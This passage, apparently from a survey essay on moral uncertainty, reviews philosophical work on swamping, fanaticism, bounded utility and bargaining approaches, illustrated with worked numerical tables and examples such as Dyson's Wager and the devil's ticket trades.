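The other remedy changes which value is the same on both views. If saving a life is equally valuable on both, absolutism makes lying infinitely bad by utilitarian standards. If lying is equally wrong on both, saving a life hardly matters on the absolutist view, and Doug should lie. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that Doug divide his credence between two versions of utilitarianism, one that matches absolutism on saving a life and one that matches it on lying. On their figures, he should lie if his credence in the version that matches on lying is at least a ninety-ninth of his credence in absolutism.

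But this works only because Doug splits utilitarianism. If he split absolutism into two versions instead, one of them would still make lying infinitely worse than letting people die, and he would have to let them die. Averaging over methods had the same problem with the floor.

### Borrowing a solution from decision theory

In *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, Baker (2024) examines whether decision theory can provide the solution that MacAskill and colleagues hope for. The obvious candidate is an upper limit on value. Baker argues that this works only if every view in which a person has any credence has such a limit, and total utilitarianism has none. Baker cites Bradley Monton's point that we can always imagine a decision helping one more orphan, who matters as much as any other.

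Some decision theorists argue that a rational person's utilities must have a limit. If a moral view is just a proposal about what utilities to have, that requirement would rule out unlimited moral views. Baker replies that it seems rational to value every extra happy day equally. Even people who doubt this can't be certain that it is irrational, and a little uncertainty is enough for swamping.

Risk aversion does not solve the problem either. On philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, a risk-averse person gives the chance of a better outcome less weight than its probability, for example by squaring it. In the floor example, squaring would raise the credence at which the linear view decides the choice from one in 40 trillion to about one in six million, which is still far below any reasonable credence in that view. As long as small probabilities keep some weight, high enough stakes will outweigh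 risk aversion. A rule that gives them no weight has other problems, such as treating a near-certain penny that comes with a tiny chance of doom as a sure gain.

Baker takes more seriously a proposal to convert choiceworthiness into a utility that can never exceed 100 and then average the results. The conversion leaves small numbers almost unchanged. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.99999 in a moderate view and 0.00001 in an extreme one.

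| Option | Moderate view | Extreme view | Average before conversion | Average after conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 10 | 9.97 |
| B | 5 | 1,000,000 | 15 | 5 |

The conversion prevents swamping here, but it also hides large differences near the limit. Suppose option A is worth 100,000 on a view with 49% credence and nothing on a rival view with 51%, while option B is worth nothing on the first view and 10,000 on the rival. After conversion, 100,000 and 10,000 both become 100, so B wins even though A is worth ten times as much on the first view as B is on the rival.

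Baker also objects that a person who is uncertain about morality should be uncertain about this use of risk aversion. They must then choose between a theory of choice with a limit and one without. Far more is at stake on the theory without a limit, so swamping may return in the choice between these theories. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) defends this conclusion in *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*, arguing that fanaticism prevails even for someone unsure whether to ignore tiny risks.

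Baker mentions that one could stop the regress by holding that people ought to follow the correct theory of choice whether or not they know what it is. Anyone who says this must explain why uncertain people shouldn't also just follow the correct moral theory, which would make the averaging pointless.

Another approach, knowledge-first decision theory, lets people disregard possibilities they know to be false, even if their credence in them is slightly above zero. That may resolve the mugger case, since we know that strangers don't have godlike powers. But Baker argues that we don't know that every high-stakes moral view is false. Every view has an amplified version that ranks options the same way but puts far more at stake. Moral arguments support both versions equally, so it is hard to see how we could know that the amplified one is false.

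Greaves and Ord respond to what they call "hysterical" theories by giving them very low credence, and the same reply can be made to Baker's argument about amplified views. But it doesn't help with the floor, because total utilitarianism puts 10²³ lives at stake without any amplification, and few philosophers would claim to know that it is false.

### Equal influence and its price

Normalisation by range or variance can prevent swamping by giving views with equal credence equal influence. Baker accepts that it prevents fanaticism but rejects it because it removes sensitivity to stakes. Someone might have equal credence in Peter Singer's demanding view about helping the global poor and in Dudeism, a tongue-in-cheek religion inspired by *The Big Lebowski* that teaches people to take it easy. After normalisation, this person would have as much reason to spend time and money on bowling and cocktails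 as on saving lives. Baker's objection is strongest when we normalise within each decision. If we normalise once, across all choices, a view can still put more weight on some choices than on others, but no view can treat morality as a whole as more important than another view does.

Gustafsson raises a different problem, which does not depend on comparing stakes between views. Suppose you have equal credence in two views and are waiting for a new argument that will raise your credence in one of them to 0.6. The choice you then face depends on which view the argument favours.

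| New argument favours | Option | Value on view 1 | Value on view 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| View 1 | Up | 5 | 1 |
| View 1 | Down | 4 | 4 |
| View 2 | Up | 1 | 5 |
| View 2 | Down | 4 | 4 |

Here, normalising within the decision amounts to following the more probable view, so you go up in either case. If view 1 is true, there is a 60% chance that the argument will favour it, so always going up has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while always going down is worth 4. The calculation is the same on view 2, so you could have known before the argument arrived that your plan was worse than always going down on both views.

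Because it may seem strange that the stakes depend on which argument turns out to be convincing, Gustafsson gives a longer case in which an independent chance event determines the choice. With the same credences, the recommended plan is worth 5.3 on each view, and another available plan is worth 6.

Floors could produce the same result. Suppose we will face one of two choices, depending on the evidence. If it favours the linear view, we must decide whether to give up one star system for a guarantee worth 0.2 on the limited view. If it favours the limited view, we must decide whether to give up half the reachable universe for an improvement worth 0.001 on that view. Someone who always follows the favoured view keeps the star system in the first case and gives up half the universe in the second. Compared with doing the opposite, they lose about 0.2 in expectation on the linear view (a 40% chance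 of losing half the universe) and about 0.08 on the limited view.

Expected choiceworthiness avoids this if the exchange rate between the views never changes. In Gustafsson's example, if one unit on each view is worth the same, going up is worth only 3.4 in either situation, so you would go down. Gustafsson grants that the exchange rate may be arbitrary. Even if all views share one scale, we have no argument for giving more credence to a moral view than to its amplified version. But an arbitrary exchange rate still prevents people from choosing plans that are wrong on every view, and Gustafsson concludes that averaging might still be the best approach. The alternative, that rationality requires certainty about morality, doesn't help anyone who is uncertain.

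One reply is to commit to a plan at the start and stick to it. Gustafsson objects that this means ignoring new moral evidence. Setting the scales by all the options available at the start is no better, since choices would then depend on options that are no longer open. Normalising over all possible options with a fixed prior keeps the exchange rate constant, which avoids the sequential problem, but Gustafsson doubts that a person's prior should affect what it is conscientious to do now.

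Any fixed exchange rate allows swamping in some possible choice, because an unbounded view can always have more at stake, but a fixed rate need not allow it in the choice about a billionth of the universe. Under extinction-to-best, for example, the linear view decides that choice only for someone almost certain of that view, though this rate also implies the implausible comparison for a single solar system. Gustafsson's argument therefore counts against adjusting the scales to suit each decision, but it gives no reason to prefer a rate that lets the linear view decide this choice.

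### Scoring options by desire

Makins suggests taking the scores from the person choosing rather than from the moral views. For each view, you ask how much you would want each option if that view were true, given your own interests and everything else you care about. You then average the strengths of these desires, weighted by your credence in each view. Since all the scores measure the strength of one person's desires, you don't need to compare units of value between moral theories.

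In Makins's example, a lottery winner can give money to a malaria charity or to close relatives. The winner has 40% credence in a utilitarian view, on which the charity is worth 1,000 and the family 10, and 60% in a view on which the charity is worth 40 and the family 60. Expected choiceworthiness therefore favours the charity, by 424 to 40. But suppose that, if utilitarianism were true, the winner's desire to give to the charity would be only three times as strong as the desire to give to the family, so the winner scores the options 30 and 10 on that view. With the other scores unchanged, the family comes out ahead, by 40 to 36.

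Makins argues that instrumental rationality, which concerns how well people's choices serve their ends, doesn't require them to care about morality to any particular degree, or to care equally whichever moral view is true. The stakes affect a person's choice only as far as the person cares about them. If someone's desires do grow in proportion to the stakes, a small credence in an unbounded view can still decide their choices, and Makins sees nothing wrong with that.

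One objection comes from motivational internalism, the theory that judging an act to be right necessarily motivates a person to do it. Makins replies that on a weak version of the theory, other motives can outweigh this motivation, and its strength doesn't have to match the stakes. Swamping would return on a version that required the strength of the motivation to match the stakes.

Makins's rule would probably allow most people to accept the floor. Few of us would want twenty galaxies of strangers twenty times as much as one galaxy, even if we were told that total utilitarianism was true. But Beckstead suspects that this same insensitivity to numbers is a mistake in the refugee experiment. People can use Makins's rule to decide how to act on their desires, however they came to have them, but not to work out how much they ought to care about ten trillion stars. A government deciding for everyone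 would also first have to choose whose desires to use.

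## What is fanaticism, and can a consistent theory of choice avoid it?

Swamping comes from multiplying a small credence in a moral theory by an enormous value. Fanaticism comes from doing the same with a small probability of an outcome, so it affects even people who have no doubts about morality. Many philosophers have tried to build a theory of choice that avoids fanaticism, but so far every such theory has strange consequences of its own.

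### Dyson's Wager

The philosopher Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, imagines that you have $2,000 to give to one of two charities. One distributes bednets, and your money would certainly prevent one death from malaria. The other studies how to compute with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that life might use it to continue for ever if the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't. Your donation to this charity would have a minute chance of bringing infinitely many blissful lives into existence.

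A finite number of lives has the same effect. If the research has a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of success and success would create 10¹⁰¹ lives, the expected number is ten, against one from the bednets. If every life adds the same value, the research has the higher expected value, although by funding it you would almost certainly be letting someone die for nothing. Even if the $2,000 could save a billion people from malaria, the research would still have the higher expected value if success would create 10¹¹⁰ lives.

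Wilkinson defines fanaticism as the claim that, for any finite good and any probability above zero, however small, there is a larger finite good such that having that probability of getting it is better than getting the smaller good for certain.

Fanaticism is different from caring about scale or taking small risks seriously. Someone who refuses to give up ten trillion stars for a small local benefit cares about scale, but if the loss is certain, they aren't gambling on anything. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) describes Kayla, who has a cough that is probably an allergy but might be COVID-19. She misses her mother's birthday because her grandfather will be there, and most people think she chooses well. A fanatic would reason the same way about any probability, however small.

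Even a person who cares rather little about scale can be a fanatic. Suppose saving 9 people is worth 1 point to you, saving 99 is worth 2 and saving 999 is worth 3. Saving a billion people is then only nine times as good as saving nine. But the points have no upper limit, so a one-in-a-million chance of saving 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ people has an expected value of 2 points, which beats saving nine people for certain. To avoid fanaticism, you need a limit on the points or some other way of handling probabilities.

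Most people at first find fanaticism absurd. Wilkinson replies that our intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false positive rate of one in 100 as on evidence with a rate of one in a million. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These are good reasons to distrust a feeling that small chances don't count. But we can recognise from the results that ignoring a 1% chance is a mistake, and nobody has comparable evidence about chances of one in 10¹⁰⁰.

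### A chain of good trades

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) gives a stronger reason to take fanaticism seriously. In its example, you are on your deathbed and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. You accept, since the new ticket offers nine more years and lowers the probability by only a tenth of a percentage point. The devil then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and with each further offer he multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999.

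| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Probability of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 99.0% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 5 × 10²¹ |

Each ticket looks better than the one before it, but the person holding the last one will almost certainly die that night.

Wilkinson builds the same chain with lives saved. It starts with saving one person for certain, then moves to a 99.9999% chance of saving 10¹⁰ people, then to a slightly lower chance of saving far more. After about 230 million steps the chance has fallen to one in 10¹⁰⁰, and the choice between the first option and the last is a finite version of Dyson's Wager.

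Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory for ranking gambles must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. They consider a series of tickets, each with a slightly lower chance of winning a much larger prize than the one before. A reckless theory, which is the same as a fanatical one, ranks the last ticket above the first, at least if the prizes grow fast enough. On a timid theory, at least one trade in some such series is not worth making, however large the prize. On a non-transitive theory, each ticket can be better than the one before although the last is not better than the first. Changing the numbers doesn't help, because if a large enough prize can always make up for a slight drop in probability, a series of slight drops leads from certainty to any probability above zero.

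Few people choose the non-transitive option. Someone who prefers each new ticket to the last, but prefers the original to the 50,000th, would pay a small fee for every trade, pay again to get the original back, and then start over. Beckstead and Thomas set this option aside, though they think their paradox should make people slightly more open to it.

The simplest way to be timid is to put a limit on value. Suppose that *t* extra years are worth *t*/(*t* + 100), which never reaches 1. Someone who maximises expected value on this scale accepts five trades and refuses the sixth. The fifth ticket is worth 0.994016, while the sixth ticket's chance of winning is too low for it to be worth more than 0.994015, even if the prize were a trillion trillion years.

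### What timidity costs

Refusing the sixth trade may seem sensible, since the fifth ticket already gives you 100,000 years almost for certain. But timid theories must also refuse small drops in probability when the prize was unlikely to begin with. Suppose you have a 10% chance of drawing the golden ticket in a raffle, which sets off a machine that saves 1,000 people. You can upgrade the machine to save 10,000, but it will then have a 1% chance of malfunctioning and saving only 999. That is clearly an improvement. So is a further upgrade to 100,000 people, with 998 saved after a malfunction. After 1,000 upgrades the machine saves 10¹⁰⁰³ people, or nobody if it malfunctions, so the chance of saving anyone has dropped from 10% to 9.9%. A theory that forbids this drop has to reject at least one of the upgrades.

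Bounded theories can also be extremely cautious about ordinary coin tosses. In another of Beckstead and Thomas's examples, option A gives you 10¹⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Option B gives you 10⁸⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If the value of 10¹⁰ happy years is very close to the theory's upper limit, the extra second of misery matters more than the extra happy years, so A is better.

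Wilkinson adds that opponents of fanaticism have trouble treating similar gambles alike. Suppose someone would rather save 1,000 people for certain than have a one-in-a-million chance of saving any number. Suppose they would also give up saving one person for a one-in-a-million chance of saving a trillion. If we multiply the lives in the second choice by 1,000, they must choose between saving 1,000 people for certain and a one-in-a-million chance of saving a quadrillion. They now refuse the gamble, even though the two choices differ only in scale.

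If they would never take the gamble, even when it means giving up only one life, their ranking must jump somewhere. Between one in a million and certainty there must be two probabilities, as close together as you like, such that no prize at the lower one is better than a trivial benefit at the higher one. Otherwise a chain of small trades would lead from the certain life to the gamble. Beckstead and Thomas describe such a jump, where creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability a trillionth of a percent below the threshold is no better than creating one life with a probability a trillionth of a percent above it.

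Wilkinson thinks both results are more absurd than fanaticism. The argument works best against people who agree that every life adds the same value but balk at the gamble. Those who think value itself levels off will deny that a thousand copies of an outcome are a thousand times as good.

### Ancient Egypt and the Indus Valley

If the value of the whole world is bounded, the better choice can also depend on how many people lived in the distant past. Suppose someone values a world containing *N* good lives at *N*/(*N* + 100), and can either create 10 good lives for certain or take an even chance of creating 21 or none. If nobody else has ever lived, the certain option has the higher expected value, at 0.0909 against 0.0868. If 1,000 people led good lives in ancient Egypt, the gamble is better, at 0.90994 against 0.90991, even though neither option affects the Egyptians. Counting only the difference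 that humanity makes from now on would avoid this, but such views conflict with stochastic dominance.

The same dependence on the past makes bounded theories favour some long shots of their own. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians record a long and happy past but can't quite rule out that their predecessors faked the records to hide horrors. One policy modestly benefits everyone if the records are true, while another benefits only a few people, and only if the records were faked. If value has an upper limit, the second policy can be better, because a world with a past as good as the one recorded has almost no room for improvement.

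A theory can avoid these examples if its ranking of options never changes when the same amount of value is added to every possible outcome. Wilkinson shows that such a theory faces a different problem, which comes from uncertainty about the past. Suppose one option saves one person for certain, another has a one-in-a-million chance of saving ten million, and someone who rejects fanaticism prefers the first. Their uncertainty about how much value ancient history contained follows a Cauchy distribution, with a 50% probability that the true amount is within a million lives of their best estimate and the remaining probability trailing off slowly in both directions.

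The total value of the world includes the past, whose value the person doesn't know. For any target total, saving one person makes the difference only if the past falls short by one life or less. The person's uncertainty is so wide that this is always less likely than the gamble paying off and making up the shortfall. The gamble is therefore more likely to reach any target, so it stochastically dominates the certain option. The person must now prefer the gamble, although they would have preferred the certain option if they had known exactly what the past was worth.

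Wilkinson then moves the example to the Indus Valley civilisation, a Bronze Age society that archaeologists understand less well than ancient Egypt. With enough years of digging, you could find out how much value its history contained. Whatever you found, you would then prefer to save one person for certain. You know this before you start digging, but you must prefer the gamble until you finish.

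The example requires enormous uncertainty, and Wilkinson concedes that we may know too much about ancient Egypt for it to arise there. We can more easily be that uncertain about the whole universe, which is why Tarsney's earlier argument from stochastic dominance used distant planets.

### What recklessness costs

The best-known problem for unbounded value is the St Petersburg game. You toss a coin until it lands heads. You save 2 people if that happens on the first toss, 4 if it happens on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected number of people saved (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, and so on), and there are infinitely many possibilities, so the expected number is infinite. If every life counts equally, playing is better than saving any finite number of people for certain. But every possible result of the game is finite, so playing is better than any result it could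 produce.

Beckstead and Thomas show that fanatics face this problem even if they don't calculate expected values. For any prize, a fanatic must accept that there is a second prize so large that a 1/2 chance of it is better than the first for certain, a third so large that a 1/4 chance of it is better than the second for certain, and so on without end. A game that offers these chances of these prizes is better than anything it could pay out. It seems obvious that if one gamble is better than every possible result of another, it is the better gamble, but this principle would make the game better than itself.

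Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* discusses another argument, from Russell and Yoaav Isaacs. You and a friend hold tickets for separate St Petersburg games, played with different coins. The two tickets are equally good. Once you learn what yours has won, which must be a finite amount, you would rather have your friend's unplayed ticket. Many theories of rational choice include the sure-thing principle, which requires you to prefer an option now if you would prefer it whatever you learned. It implies that your friend's ticket is already better than yours, and by the same reasoning that yours is better than your friend's.

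Someone could also make money out of this. After seeing the result, a fanatic would pay a fee to swap it for a ticket just like the original, and so would have done better not to look.

The Indus Valley argument relies on a similar principle, that if nothing you could learn would make an option the better one, it is not the better one now. Russell proves that this principle, together with stochastic dominance, rules out fanaticism, so nobody can use it to argue for fanaticism. Russell also finds a contradiction in the principle that distant events beyond our influence never change which option is better.

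To see the contradiction, let *W* be the number of lives won in a St Petersburg game. Lottery *X* has the same chances as the game, but each prize is one life smaller (1, 3, 7 and so on). Lottery *Y* has the same chances and prizes as *X*. Getting *W* lives is better than playing either lottery, so if distant events are irrelevant, getting *W* lives here and another *W* in a faraway galaxy should be better than playing *X* here and *Y* there. But suppose the lotteries also depend on an extra coin. On heads, *X* gives one life and *Y* gives 2*W* − 1, and on tails they swap. Each lottery still has the chances and prizes described above, but together they always give exactly 2*W* lives, the same as the supposedly better combination.

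Wilkinson replies by weakening the principle. In the new version, distant events are irrelevant when they are statistically independent of our options, as Egyptian history is of anything we might do today. Russell's lotteries depend on the same coin, so the new version doesn't cover them, but it still covers the argument about Egypt. To support the weakened principle, Wilkinson offers a narrower sure-thing principle, which applies only if every possible discovery would leave you with the same pair of options, each shifted by the same amount. Digging in the Indus Valley meets this condition, but learning what your St Petersburg ticket has won does not.

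As far as Wilkinson can tell, the weaker principle is consistent with fanaticism and stochastic dominance. But it supports much more than fanaticism, because together with stochastic dominance it implies nearly every ranking that expected value theory gives. It therefore rules out even a mild preference for saving 10 people for certain over an even chance of saving 21. Anyone who thinks such caution is reasonable has a reason to reject the principle.

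Infinite goods cause a further problem. If a tiny chance of some vast finite good is better than a certain utopia, the same chance of an infinite good is better still. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who are nearly sure that infinite value is impossible and must divide their resources between building a utopia and searching for infinite value. Fanatics would spend almost everything on the search. Each failure would lower the probability of success, but they would continue as long as it stayed above zero.

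Beckstead and Thomas think fanaticism might change few decisions today, because a flourishing civilisation is most likely to find an infinite good, if one exists. But the reasons for those decisions would be peculiar. For instance, the main reason to avoid smoking might be the chance of living until somebody discovers how to make life infinitely valuable.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Another response is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a 1714 letter, and the philosophers Bradley Monton and Nicholas Smith have revived the idea. Smith argues that people can't calculate probabilities with perfect precision, so any rule of choice must allow a margin of error. If we may ignore outcomes with zero probability, we may therefore also ignore those whose probability is close enough to zero. Monton argues that we live only once and make too few decisions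 for the results of extreme long shots to average out.

Wilkinson replies to Smith that the margin of error would need its own margin. If we may ignore probabilities up to some threshold, then we may also ignore those slightly above it, and eventually all of them. Smith prefers a version in which the threshold varies with the choice, which avoids this problem but doesn't exclude fanaticism. Wilkinson replies to Monton that how well the world goes depends on the decisions of countless people, and the long shots can average out across all of them. That reply assumes that each person should follow the policy that would be best for everyone to follow, which Monton could deny.

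A simple threshold also depends on how finely we describe outcomes. If the devil offers an even chance of ten happy years, we could call that one outcome with a probability of one half, or we could list all the slightly different ways the ten years might go, each too improbable to count. Beckstead and Thomas therefore consider tail discounting, which ignores the very best and very worst results of each gamble, up to some total probability, except to break ties.

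Tail discounting makes the description irrelevant, but it still has the sudden jump at the threshold described earlier and permits gambles just above it. If we ignore the best and worst 1 in 100,000, a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of a large enough prize is still better than any certain good.

In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek suggests ignoring outlandish possibilities instead of improbable ones. Pascal's mugger is easy to dismiss if the offer depends on magic. But suppose a warlord promises to release medicine for millions of children, in return for your pocket change, if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn a week from now. The odds are terrible, yet most people would pay. Kaczmarek argues that this is because snow in Los Angeles fits our understanding of the world, whereas we would have to abandon that understanding if the magic worked.

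This distinction seems right for muggers, but it is harder to apply to physics, because physicists disagree about fundamental questions and a possibility that is ordinary on one theory can break the laws of nature on another. Kaczmarek therefore counts an event as outlandish only if it requires theories that together have a tiny probability. This brings back a threshold, now applied to theories. It is also unclear whether Dyson's Wager is outlandish, since it depends on a structure that physicists can describe but that the universe probably lacks.

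### Small changes to ordinary probabilities

Tarsney (2023) points out in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that most real long shots differ from Dyson's Wager. A voter's candidate usually has a fair chance of winning, and one more vote raises it very slightly. Work to prevent human extinction also slightly changes a probability that is neither close to 0 nor close to 1. Some rules of choice ignore improbable outcomes, but the outcomes in these cases are not improbable. If the risk of extinction is 50%, someone who follows such a rule will sacrifice just as much for a minute reduction as someone who maximises expected value.

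A limit on utility doesn't reliably help either. Suppose the limit is 1, extinction has a 1% probability and a value of about 0, and the future's value will be within a billionth of the limit if humanity survives. A health programme would add 0.0001 to the value of a world that is about to end, but less than a billionth to a flourishing one. Its expected gain is about a millionth, so lowering the risk of extinction by two in a million would be better. If the programme added 0.0001 in both cases, the reduction in risk would have to exceed one in 10,000 to be better.

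Rejecting all such long shots requires a stronger rule, under which some certain improvement is always better than moving a small enough probability from any worse outcome to any better one. Tarsney proves that this rule produces circular rankings. The table shows a small example with four equally likely states of the world, for someone who counts a 25% shift in probability as small. The numbers are units of improvement, such as extra years of good life.

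| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| After step 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| After step 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| After step 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| After step 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Each step adds one unit in every state and takes away five in one state, a different one each time. Since the rule puts a certain gain ahead of avoiding any loss that has a 25% chance, it favours every step. But after four steps the person has gone from 5 units for certain to 4 units for certain. For someone whose threshold is one in a million, the same thing happens with a million states and a million steps.

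Besides the rule, the proof assumes only that any outcome could be a little better, that a better outcome for certain is preferable to a worse one for certain, and that preferences should not run in a circle. Tarsney allows that one might give up the last assumption. With a threshold of 10⁻¹⁵, the shortest circle would have 10¹⁵ steps, so it would be hard to exploit. Still, Tarsney regards circular preferences as a very serious drawback.

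Tarsney prefers to leave some gambles unranked. In the table, a person might begin with a single preference, for 5 units in every state over 4 in every state. They may take the first three steps, but each choice commits them to ranking what they took at least as high as what they gave up. These commitments rule out the fourth step, because its result would be worse than the starting point. They stop with 3 units in three of the four states and 8 in the other. Tarsney admits that this much caution might be unreasonable, though not obviously irrational.

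Two people with the same values could then rank the same gambles differently because of their earlier choices. Leaving gambles unranked also gives up completeness, so some losses may have no exact size on the scale from extinction to the best feasible future.

### Where the dispute stands

Wilkinson accepts fanaticism and concludes that "the cure is worse than the disease". Beckstead and Thomas find every option unpalatable and don't choose between them, and Russell doesn't know whether fanaticism is true. The table lists the main drawback of each position.

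| Position | Main price |
|---|---|
| Accept fanaticism | Some gambles are better than anything they could pay out, and any chance of an infinite good beats every finite one |
| Put a limit on utility | Choices depend on the distant past, and small changes in the risk of extinction can still outweigh large certain benefits |
| Ignore the tails | Near the threshold, a minute difference in probability outweighs any difference in the prize |
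| Always prefer a certain improvement to a tiny shift in probability | Preferences run in a circle |
| Leave some gambles unranked | Rankings depend on earlier choices, and some futures may have no exact value |
| Deny that "better than" is transitive | A person can pay for a series of trades that returns them to where they started |

Swamping can also make people reckless when they are nearly sure of a timid theory. Beckstead and Thomas prove that this happens, however the theories' scales are matched, if people apply expected utility theory to their moral uncertainty and respect every ranking on which all the theories they find credible agree.

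The 2024 blog post *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* rejects the demand for a theory. It responds to the devil's trades by arguing that decision theory is a tool that stops working when values are huge, and that people can put it aside without being irrational, as they did for most of history. That is a natural reaction to the 50,000th ticket, but the early trades are good ones, and someone who puts the theory aside still has to decide when to stop trading.

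## What if moral views bargained instead of being added up?

Expected choiceworthiness needs a common scale for all moral views, and on some scales a minute credence in the linear view determines whether to accept a floor. Some philosophers try to avoid both problems by imagining a negotiation between moral views. Each view has representatives whose power depends only on the person's credence in that view, not on how much is at stake according to it. The person does whatever the representatives would agree on.

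### A parliament in the head

Bostrom suggested in 2006 that someone unsure which moral view is right could act as if each view had delegates in an internal parliament. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, work out how such a parliament might vote. Someone with 40% credence in a view gives it 40 delegates out of 100. Before voting, the delegates can trade votes, propose new options and agree on compromises. They believe that a lottery will then pick the winner, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes, but in fact the option with the most votes wins.

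The deception gives the majority a reason to bargain. Under ordinary majority voting, 51 delegates can ignore the other 49. In a lottery, even one delegate has a 1% chance of getting their way, so it is worth offering them something. But actually holding the lottery could lead a person to do something they are 99% sure is terrible, which would be odd. Real politicians would soon notice the deception, but we can stipulate that imaginary delegates never do.

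In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira has to choose between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, which favours the pie because she would enjoy it most. She has 30% credence that pigs matter but clams don't, 10% that all animals matter, and 20% that eating pork is forbidden. She would order the pie if she followed her most probable view, or the clams if she chose the dish most likely to be permissible (50%). Newberry and Ord expect the delegates to settle on the lentils, which few of them would choose first but none strongly opposes. They give no formula for the negotiation, so this is a judgement about how it would go.

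The main objection is that the parliament's choices can run in a circle. Suppose three views have equal credence, and rank three options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two-thirds of the delegates then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Voting on one decision at a time also prevents delegates from trading votes on matters they barely care about for votes on matters they care about a great deal, so the person can end up with a series of choices that is worse on every view than another available series. A single session covering every decision in a lifetime would solve this, but nobody could work out what it would decide. Newberry and Ord think some problem of this kind is almost unavoidable for any method that avoids fanaticism.

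They also claim that the parliament has an advantage because averaging tends to neglect compromises. Suppose three options score 10 and 1, 1 and 10, and 5 and 5 on two views. Averaging never selects the 5-5 option, whatever the credences and the exchange rate between the views. But a coin toss between the other two options has an expected score of 5.5 on both views, so two equal groups of delegates who expect a coin toss and judge it by its expected score would also reject the compromise. They would agree to it only if they disliked risk.

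### Bargaining with a formula

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, leave out the voting and use a formula that the mathematician John Nash devised for bargaining between people. The formula needs a disagreement point, which is the outcome if the talks fail. For two views with credences *p*₁ and *p*₂, the person chooses the option A that makes this product as large as possible:

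(*u*₁(A) − *d*₁)^*p*₁ × (*u*₂(A) − *d*₂)^*p*₂

Here *u*₁(A) is the value of A on view 1, and *d*₁ is the value of the disagreement point on that view. If we multiply all of view 1's numbers by 1,000, the product grows by the same factor for every option, so the choice stays the same. The formula therefore doesn't need a common scale for the views. Splitting a view into two identical theories that share its credence also changes nothing, because their exponents add up to the original one.

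The difficulty is that nobody knows what would happen if the imaginary talks failed. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider possibilities including each view getting its worst available result, a lottery in which each view wins with probability equal to our credence in it, and a fixed outcome such as doing nothing.

The choice matters a great deal for floors. Take the earlier case in which humanity has an even chance of using the universe well and an even chance of achieving nothing, and a floor guarantees a flourishing solar system but gives up a billionth of the stars. On the view with a low limit, the floor raises expected value from 0.5 to 0.9. On the linear view, it lowers expected value by half a billionth. If the only options are to adopt the floor or not, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's formula gives these results:

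| Disagreement point | What the formula recommends |
|---|---|
| The worse option on each view | A lottery in which the floor's chance equals the credence in the limited view |
| No floor | No floor, at any credence in the linear view above zero |
| Extinction | The floor, if the odds on the linear view are below about 440 million to 1 |

In the middle row, the linear side loses nothing if the talks fail, so it can veto the floor. A person with a one-in-a-trillion credence in the linear view would have to reject the floor, which is no better than swamping. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge that their method only partly resists fanaticism. A view with little credence can still prevail if its side would lose almost nothing from failed talks and the other side would lose a lot.

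Their main objection to the method is that its advice depends on how we group decisions. Jenny, for example, has equal credence in total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must decide whether to kill one person to save two, and whether to give a million dollars to homeless people or to work on preventing extinction.

| Jenny's choice | Total utilitarianism | Common-sense morality |
|---|---|---|
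| Kill one, prevent extinction | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, prevent extinction | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If the two sides bargain over both matters together, each gets its way on the one it cares about more, and the result is worth 9 on both views. If they bargain over each matter separately, the formula tells Jenny to toss a coin for each, which is worth 0 on average on both views. Combining every decision in her life is impractical, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see no principled way to combine only some of them. Averaging doesn't have this problem when the moral issues are independent of each other. Partly for this reason, their draft tentatively preferred a form of averaging, but the published version (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt 2024) leaves open which approach is better.

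### Dividing the resources first

Many donors who are unsure which cause matters most divide their money between causes. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant 2025) builds a theory on this habit. Each moral view has a representative, who gets a share of the person's resources equal to the person's credence in that view. The representatives may spend their shares as they like or make deals with each other. If talks fail, each representative spends their own share, so the disagreement point is no longer an arbitrary choice.

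Deals matter because spending separately can be wasteful. In one example, Jane is evenly split between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to create people. Spending all her money on fertility treatment is worth 10 on the utilitarian view and −10 on the anti-natalist view, and spending it on contraception is worth the reverse. If each view's representative spends half the money on their favourite cause, the effects cancel, which is worth 0 on both views. Spending it all on malaria nets is worth 3 on both views. The representatives therefore agree to spend everything on nets, although neither would do so alone.

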